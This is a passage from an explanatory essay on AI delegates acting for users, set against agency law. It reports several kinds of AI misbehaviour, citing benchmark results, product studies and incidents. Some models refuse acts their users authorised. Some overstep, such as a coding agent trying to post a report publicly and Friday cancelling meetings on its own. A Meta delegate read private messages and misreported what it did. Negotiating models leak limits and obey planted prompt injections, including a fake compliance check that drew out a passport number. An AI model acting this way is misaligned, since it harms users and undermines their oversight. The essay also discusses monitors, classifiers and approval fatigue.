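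Model developers have written guidance on filling such gaps. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its published rules for models, OpenAI expects a model working on its own to fill in details that an instruction leaves out, while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. The October 2025 version of the rules adds that a model can limit the harm from its mistakes by staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on character. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have good values and be extremely good at its job, as a person can.

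Any of this would be good advice for a new assistant, and a delegate that followed it would probably have shown Yeh a list of tables. But a delegate can't control a cancellation fee until it notices the fee, and general advice can't guarantee that it will.

### When the principal changes his mind

An agent should follow what her principal wants at the time she acts, even if he wanted something else when he gave the order. *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) tests this as part of SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, hospital bills, rents and second-hand sales. In each, a model bargains for a simulated principal, who might tell it to accept $160 or more, to ask about anything between $145 and $160, and never to go below $145.

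Liu turned five duties from agency law into events that a computer can find in the log. Loyalty means the model must never agree to less than the principal's limit. Obedience means it must ask whenever its instructions require it to, and confidentiality means it must keep the principal's secrets, including the limit. A model succeeds only if it keeps these three duties, makes a deal when an acceptable one exists and walks away when none does. Liu recorded the other two duties, candour and diligence, separately.

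In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 13 percent met only the old limit. That is a poor result, because an assistant who read "nothing under $155 now" and then settled for $150 would look careless. This is also the easy version of the problem, since a few lines of code could check every offer against a numeric limit. When a client cancels the consultant's workshop, the delegate receives no new limit and has to connect the client's message with Monday's instruction about the hotel.

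Liu ran 17 models with downloadable weights through 1,435 of the negotiations. The table gives results for six of the models and for a simple program Liu wrote to show that the tasks were possible.

| Negotiator | Succeeded without a breach | Agreed or shared a document without a required approval | Revealed the principal's limit | Obeyed an order planted in the other side's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
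| Program with fixed rules | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 7% | 6% | 31% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 2% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 12% | 40% | 57% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The last column covers only the negotiations in which the other side planted an order. Across all 17 models, 48 percent of the agreements involved at least one breach, so a user who learns only that his delegate reached an agreement knows little about how well it represented him.

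The best delegates of late 2026 would probably do better than the models Liu tested. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models or any model larger than gpt-oss-120b, and turned extended reasoning off or down in the models that offer it. The fixed program also had an advantage because Liu knew how the scenarios label sensitive documents when writing it.

### Orders from strangers

The consultant's assistant knows which messages come from her employer. If a hotel writes that assistants must confirm their employer's passport number, she sees an odd request from the hotel. A language model receives the consultant's instructions and the hotel's email as parts of the same text, and can mistake the email's contents for the consultant's instructions. Engineers call an attack that exploits this a *prompt injection*.

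In one of Liu's negotiations, the other side's message included a fake compliance check that told AI systems acting for customers to confirm the account holder's passport number and full home address. Gemma-4-12B supplied both. Planted orders like this raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. False deadlines raised it by only 1 point, and invented legal limits did not raise it at all, although salespeople have long used both on human buyers. AI delegates may therefore resist ordinary pressure fairly well and still fall for a message that most human assistants would find suspicious.

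Some products do much better. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, reports a test by Trajectory Labs of 720 attacks through planted text. None succeeded against Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software on a user's computer, when an automatic reviewer checked its steps. Against Codex, OpenAI's rival product, 5.8 percent succeeded with an automatic reviewer and 19 percent when Codex had full access. Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 240, and attackers who fail can try new attacks.

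People also fall for forged instructions, such as fake invoices sent to accounts departments. But a fraudster has to deceive each human assistant separately, and the second may be warier than the first. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a message that fools one customer's delegate will probably fool thousands. Once somebody notices the problem, the operator can correct all the copies in an afternoon, which no employer could do with thousands of human assistants.

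### Permission built into the software

A human agent has a personal reason to respect a limit. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery. If she spends $150 without authority, she owes the extra $50. Software can't owe anything, so the operator must enforce the limit another way.

The operator can remove a delegate's ability to send email altogether, so that it can't send one by misreading an instruction. Vogel recommends separating permission to read an inbox from permission to write in the user's name, and cites another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, who said that Instinct had sent an email for her without consulting her. The email was innocuous, but she had no chance to stop it. At FlowFuse, only the chief executive may send his mail, and an operator could build the same rule into a delegate.

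Liu tried something similar on Qwen3.5-9B. A guard in the code checked each binding step against the model's authority, which removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. The overall success rate did not rise significantly, because the guard did not check messages and the model kept revealing secrets in them. A written checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference either.

Revealing a limit can do as much harm as accepting a bad offer. When Liu added a sentence to the fixed program's messages that stated the limit, the other side offered exactly that amount and held to it, so the program lost everything it had gained by bargaining. Real opponents may exploit the information less ruthlessly. Even so, a list of reserved acts for AI delegates should probably include disclosure, which the Uniform Power of Attorney Act's list doesn't mention, because a delegate may have read ten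 years of its user's mail and can write to a stranger within seconds.

Outsiders also need a way to know that a delegate has permission. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a person entitled to use a website should ordinarily be able to use it through a delegate, which would identify its purpose and who authorised it. A hotel could then tell whose delegate it was dealing with, but it would still have to ask about an unusual order, such as one for four thousand bedrooms.

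Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, put the user's permissions in a file that the delegate can read, including spending limits, approved suppliers, exclusions and how far the delegate may act alone. Greenwood gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a contract listing its duties and ran it through 47 scenarios. In all 47 scenarios, the model passed the check on giving users a chance to confirm. A second language model judged whether each response as a whole met the expected standard, and passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all 7 business cases.

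Some of the model's failures were refusals to do things the user had authorised, like the babysitter who played card games and left the credit card unused. Newer models may still face this trade-off. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B instructions from PrincipalBench, another loyalty test, the model committed fewer breaches but reached agreement in only 26 percent of negotiations, down from 59 percent. Greenwood's results are weaker evidence about current products because they come from one old model and include only seven business cases.

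A grant also has to name the right kind of act. Claude Code lets users exempt certain commands from approval. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, 43 percent of active users had set very broad exemptions, such as one for anything written in the programming language Python. A Python program can delete files, send email or move money, so this exemption is much closer to the widow's "all acts that a principal could do" than to permission for one tool.

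### Approving without reading

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 percent of requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

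Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* provides better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the program. Partway through each session, a research firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the firm was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
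| Anthropic's automatic reviewer | 937 (89%) |
| Either of them | 943 (90%) |

The testers stopped only 6 commands that the reviewer would have allowed. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They worked in isolated test environments, so they had less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But neither point comes close to explaining such a large gap.

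*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar change in ordinary work, based on 11,429 reviews in which 400 people checked AI-written code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they made 22 percent fewer comments on particular lines. They may have learned, correctly, that the code was usually good. Improvements in the models don't easily explain the rise, because it followed each reviewer's experience and not the calendar. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

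The invented figures from the office example illustrate what such approval is worth. If software is wrong 10 percent of the time and each error costs $500, letting it act alone costs an average of $50 per decision. If reading a request costs $5, approving each step costs an average of $48.20 when the user catches 13.6 percent of errors. When he catches only 5 percent, it costs $52.50, so skipping the review is cheaper.

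On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers. The reviewer is a *classifier*, a separate program that checks each step for destructive, irreversible or unauthorised actions. In one case, Claude Code failed to upload a report to a company's internal drive and then tried to post it on a public website, but the classifier blocked it. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement in another coding product. Its classifier sends the reasons for a block back to the delegate, which can often find a safer way to continue, and users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of conversations.

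Both companies have put an automated supervisor between the delegate and its user, much as a brokerage firm has someone approve discretionary trades. This supervisor can still make mistakes. Apollo Research found that even an improved version of Anthropic's classifier missed 7 percent of a new set of attacks, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-risk changes to live systems. A classifier also can't replace the principal, because even if it can detect that deleting a folder is dangerous, it can't determine whether the consultant still wants to hold his workshop in October.

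Users seem to engage more with questions about what they want. They rejected Claude Code's plans for a whole job 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single commands. This difference suggests dividing decisions roughly as lawyers and clients do, with the user deciding what the job is for and the software and its reviewer handling most of the steps. It doesn't prove that users catch more mistakes in plans, because a rejection may only mean that someone changed their mind.

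### Buying time before deciding

German law requires an agent to wait for the principal's answer unless waiting is dangerous. Researchers at the University of Southern California discovered how hard it is to give software a version of this rule when they began using a system called Electric Elves around 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how each member of the group had a program called Friday, which could reschedule its user's meetings, order their lunch and volunteer them for presentations. Friday contacted users by handheld computer or mobile phone, and it learned from their past answers what to do and when to ask.

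At first, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether the user was coming. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. This worked better in some ways, but once the system was running day and night it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
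- Pynadath's Friday ran out of time waiting for an answer and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.
- One user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Under the European draft code, an agent may also stop waiting for a principal who doesn't answer, but she is expected to have a decent idea of what he would want, and Friday often didn't have one.

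The researchers' remedy was to have Friday plan a whole sequence of steps, which could include postponing the meeting to give the user more time. It compared sequences by their expected value. If Friday asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the value is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] × [Q_Friday(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is how likely the user is to reply at time t, and F(T) is the chance that he has replied by T. Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or by Friday, and W is the burden that waiting that long puts on everyone else. The first part covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers cases where Friday has to decide. Postponing the meeting adds a fixed burden of its own but reduces W.

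Some invented figures show why postponing can help. Suppose Friday has to tell four colleagues whether its user will attend a meeting. It guesses right 70 percent of the time, and a wrong answer costs $200. Keeping the colleagues in the room costs $4 a minute. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes costs $15 in disruption, but nobody has to wait in the room. The user has a 40 percent chance of replying within five minutes and a 90 percent chance within fifteen, and always answers correctly. For simplicity, the colleagues wait the full time even if he replies early.

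| Sequence | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 30% × $200 | $60 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, then decide | 5 × $4 + 60% × $60 | $56 |
| Ask, wait 15 minutes, then decide | 15 × $4 + 10% × $60 | $66 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask, then decide | $15 + 10% × $60 | $21 |

One postponement costs only $15, but 50 would cost $750, so Friday had to plan ahead. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version made many thousands of decisions over several months and that these were consistently sensible. Users could also forbid Friday to take particular actions or require it to leave certain decisions to them.

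The German and Swiss rules specify when an agent may stop waiting, but they don't cover how an agent can sometimes make waiting safer. The consultant's delegate could ask the hotel to hold the rooms until seven in the morning, an hour after his flight lands. If the hotel agreed, the delegate would no longer have to guess whether the consultant would pay a higher price. A human assistant could do the same, though she might feel awkward asking for a favour late at night.

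### Drafts and notices

Completed staff work required the officer to work hard so that the chief had less to do. In the Zurich experiments, people who could only recommend often made no effort. But an AI delegate can draft a reply to every message in the inbox within minutes, and it will keep finishing its drafts even if the consultant discarded yesterday's.

Although an AI delegate can draft replies quickly, its principal still needs just as long to read them. A consultant who finds 60 polished replies before breakfast is in much the same position as a tester facing the fiftieth request. The delegate can help by giving him less to read, or by drafting differently. For an invitation that depends on his wishes, it could prepare one letter accepting and another declining. He would then have to choose between them, and might notice the sort of mistake he would miss in a single finished letter.

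Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving drafts to acting on notices. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an Anthropic study in which new users, who mostly approved each action beforehand, interrupted the program in about 5 percent of turns, while experienced users let it run and interrupted in about 9 percent. On the most complex tasks, the program stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that the longest unsupervised sessions exceeded forty minutes.

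This suits programming because programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files. It suits correspondence less well because, as Vogel points out, a user may get a refund for a mistaken purchase but can't take back an intimate disclosure. A delegate that works for forty minutes could also send hundreds of letters before anyone reads the first notice.

The operator can partly solve this by having the delegate announce an email and then wait ten minutes before sending it, so the user has time to object. Human assistants rarely do this because they would have to remember to come back to each message, but software can easily keep track of a hundred delayed emails. The delay doesn't help if the user is asleep, so the delegate should not treat silence in the middle of the night as permission for anything that needs the user's specific approval.

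### A record that the delegate can't edit

Section 8.12 of the Restatement requires an agent to keep accounts, which many human agents do badly because it takes time. An operator needs almost no effort to record every message an AI delegate reads and every step it takes, so this should be the easiest convention to carry over.

A record is less useful if it contains only the delegate's reports about itself. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* describes an AI delegate from Meta that browsed a writer's texts without consent and then misreported what it was doing. The user needs a log produced by the system around the delegate, just as an accountant checking the widow's affairs would want bank statements as well as her daughter's notebook.

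Companies do not always keep or check such logs. EqualAI, which Vogel runs, ran a simulated crisis at an invented company for senior executives and found that the company's audit trails were too thin to reconstruct what an AI delegate had done. Vogel also cites a public list by the security firm Manifold of 59 incidents since July 2025. Security controls detected only 11 of them, and the median incident took 70 days to be discovered. After that long, an employer probably could no longer cancel a hotel booking or recover a leaked passport number.

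A very complete log also makes a user's silence harder to interpret. The consultant's human assistant could infer little from his silence about line 43 of a 60-line report, and an AI delegate can easily produce 6,000 lines. If the user hasn't opened the log, the delegate should infer nothing from his silence about what he wants. It should put anything it did beyond his instructions at the top of a short summary, and the operator should have a separate program check that nothing is missing.

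### Freedom that grows with a good record

An employer can reasonably let a human assistant do more after a year of good work, but none of the assumptions behind that decision is safe with an AI delegate. He assumes that she will be the same person next month, that she has learned from his corrections, and that her care with small matters is some evidence of how she will handle larger ones.

The operator may replace the model overnight, and even a larger model from the same family can be worse at representing its user. In Liu's tests, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 50 percent of negotiations and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 28 percent. A user who had spent six months learning to trust the first model might not notice the switch until the second had revealed his negotiating limit to several people. The user's corrections to the old model carry over only if the operator stores them where the new one can use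 them.

Good behaviour in ordinary conditions is also weak evidence of how an AI delegate will respond to an attack. A human assistant who has handled 500 hotel emails sensibly is unlikely to send out a passport number because the next email contains an official-looking notice. An AI delegate with the same record might send it if none of those 500 emails contained a planted instruction.

Users are giving the software more freedom. In June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules for skipping approval, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of them had probably seen it perform well for months. But 50 good decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. A delegate that makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 20 still has about an 8 percent chance of getting through 50 without one, and a user who approves without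 reading may not have noticed its mistakes.

Operators have much better evidence about how a model behaves than any single user. An employer learns about one assistant from one career, whereas an operator can examine millions of decisions by copies of the same model and test a new version on thousands of old cases before releasing it. If operators published the results for each kind of act, users could extend permission for diary changes without extending it for payments. They would also have reason to withdraw permission when the model changed, until the new version passed the same tests.

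For three years the consultant saw his assistant's confirmations of the October hotel and never objected. That record is evidence of what he wants in October and of how good her judgment is. A delegate that has read the old emails may reasonably conclude that he would take the same hotel at the same price. But the record isn't evidence of the delegate's own judgment, so he has little reason yet to let the delegate decide what to do when the hotel raises its price by a third.
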